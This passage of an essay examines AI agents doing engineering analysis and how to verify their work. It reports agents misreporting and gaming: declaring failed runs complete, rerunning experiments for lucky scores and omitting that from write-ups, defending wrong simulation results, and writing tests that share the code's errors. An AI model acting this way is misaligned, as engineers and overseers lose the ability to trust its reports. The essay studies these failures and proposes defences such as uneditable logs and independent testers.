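The agents' mistakes are often hard to see. *False Summit and Silent Drift* (Chiang and He, 2026) describes a researcher with no background in fluid mechanics who used GPT and Claude models to simulate a furnace for growing graphene. Several simulations converged and looked plausible but used the wrong physics. In one, graphene covered the surface about 200 times too fast, and the AI system defended the wrong result with sophisticated arguments through three revisions of the simulation model. In another, a gas speed four times too high went uncorrected through 13 further prompts.

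This affects whether the same people can answer for the work. An engineer can honestly sign an agent's analysis only if they know enough to find such errors, and the agent makes it easier to produce an analysis without that knowledge. Chiang and He's remedy was to set a numerical check before each stage, based on hand calculations or conservation laws, and never to accept the AI system's explanation as evidence. For example, with the surface reaction switched off, the methane should stay evenly spread through the furnace. This is one case study, but the rule takes little effort to follow and would suit a design office.

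Agents also report failed work as finished. In Gao and colleagues' test, GPT-5.6 Sol declared the task complete in 87% of its failed runs, and Claude Opus 5 did so in 74%. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a similar problem in research. Epoch AI, a research group, gave two models thousands of dollars' worth of computing time to invent a new method for training AI. The better one achieved 15% of the gain from a recent human-designed method. Both models reran nearly identical experiments to get a better score by chance. One write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and the other left them out.

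That was machine-learning research, but the same practice would do damage in a safety analysis. If an agent made ten sets of the 59 runs used for a reactor accident and reported only the set with the lowest maximum, the confidence would fall from 95% to about 61%, and nothing in the report would show it. A person could do this too, but an agent can do it overnight at almost no cost. The defense is a log that records every run and that the agent cannot edit. Starostina and colleagues recorded every message, result and cost in this way, and used a separate program for the scoring.

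A test also led them to keep people in charge of setting up the simulation. They asked six language models to set one up themselves for a bar whose best design was known, and five produced a working study in most sessions. The weakest model accepted simulations that ran but measured the wrong thing, and it reported success.

### One model checking another

A company might try to solve these problems by having a second AI model review the first. Older research on human checkers offers some support for this. *Error control in member design* simulated how some engineers design the rafter of a steel frame and others check it, and found that two separate checks were often enough to nearly eliminate failures from human error. But *Human error in structural reliability IV*, which tested practicing engineers on calculations with planted errors, concluded that the existing models of checking were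 too simple.

Two checks help most when they miss different things. If each check misses 20% of errors independently, both miss 4%. If their misses are correlated, with a correlation of $\rho$, the chance that both miss an error is

$$p^2 + \rho\,p\,(1-p)$$

where $p$ is the chance that one check misses it. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) measured a correlation of about 0.25 between the errors of 15 language models judging the same claims. With that figure, both checks miss 8% of errors, twice as many. The claims were not about engineering, so the number is only a rough guide.

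Better models may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated between accurate models and between models from the same developer. Adding more models also helps less than one might expect. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time, and a majority vote of 15 models scored 84%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

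The same thing happens within a single agent. Hamdi and colleagues examined 249 cases in which an agent finished and submitted finite-element code that was wrong. In 28.5% of them, the agent's own tests contained the same mistake as the code. In one case, the model misread a material property and used the same misreading to calculate the expected answers. Telling an agent to review its own work may not help. When Shi and Zhang added such an instruction, the success rate stayed at 106 out of 110.

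Hamdi and colleagues got much better results by having GPT-6 Astra write the code and Claude Fable 5.1 test it. The tester worked from the problem statement and could run the code but not read it. All three attempts were correct 88.8% of the time, against 79.4% for Fable and 68.8% for Astra when each wrote code alone in one attempt. With the roles reversed, the tester found two errors in a program that matched a known solution to about eleven decimal places but failed under other loads. Part of the gain may come from the extra attempts, and the tester still approved 6 wrong programs out of 85.

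The arrangement resembles Toronto's in 1969, when the city used its own programs to recalculate major designs from the drawings. A reviewer, whether a person or a machine, can find a missing brace by building a second model from the drawings instead of starting from the first model's files and inheriting its assumptions.

This matters more as files grow. If an agent produces 2,000 lines of input with one wrong support, an engineer who reads 100 of them at random has a 5% chance of finding it. Regulators could ask for a shorter account of the design. Most of the stent designs changed 800 to 1,200 values, but the agent had built them from two or three repeated shapes that 27 to 40 values could describe. The concrete code's 1995 commentary similarly told officials to ask for skeleton data. A short account helps only if it lists the assumptions that matter, so the reviewer still has to compare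 it with the full model.

### What a computer-checked proof can settle

When a dispute is about mathematics, a proof can replace both testing and trust. A proof checker is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the stated rules. The reviewer still has to read the statement being proved and its assumptions, but not the proof itself, however long it is and whether a person or an AI model wrote it.

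A proof could show, for example, that a finite-element program's answer for the tapered bar is within 1% of the exact solution of its equations. That would settle verification for the bar, but it would not show that the wall holding the bar is rigid or that the steel has the stated stiffness. Similarly, a valid proof that the Hartford program had solved its equations correctly would not have prevented the roof's collapse, because the designers counted on bracing that the outer bars of the finished roof did not have.

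The reactor pipe error of 1979 shows how much the usefulness of a proof depends on the statement being proved. A proof that PIPESTRESS added the stresses with their signs, as its programmers intended, would have succeeded without revealing the error. An attempt to prove that the real stress can never exceed the program's answer would have failed and exposed it. Of the three ways to combine the stresses, only adding them without signs can be proved to give an upper limit. Taking the square root of the sum of the squares relies on the two peaks seldom coinciding in an earthquake, which only earthquake records can support.

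A proof can still help with the physics, because it forces somebody to write down the assumptions. One of the faulty furnace simulations used an equation for gas of constant density. A proof that this equation is equivalent to the correct one would have had to assume constant density explicitly. That assumption is easy to question once it is written down, because the gas entered at room temperature and reached 1,000°C, and its density changed about fourfold.
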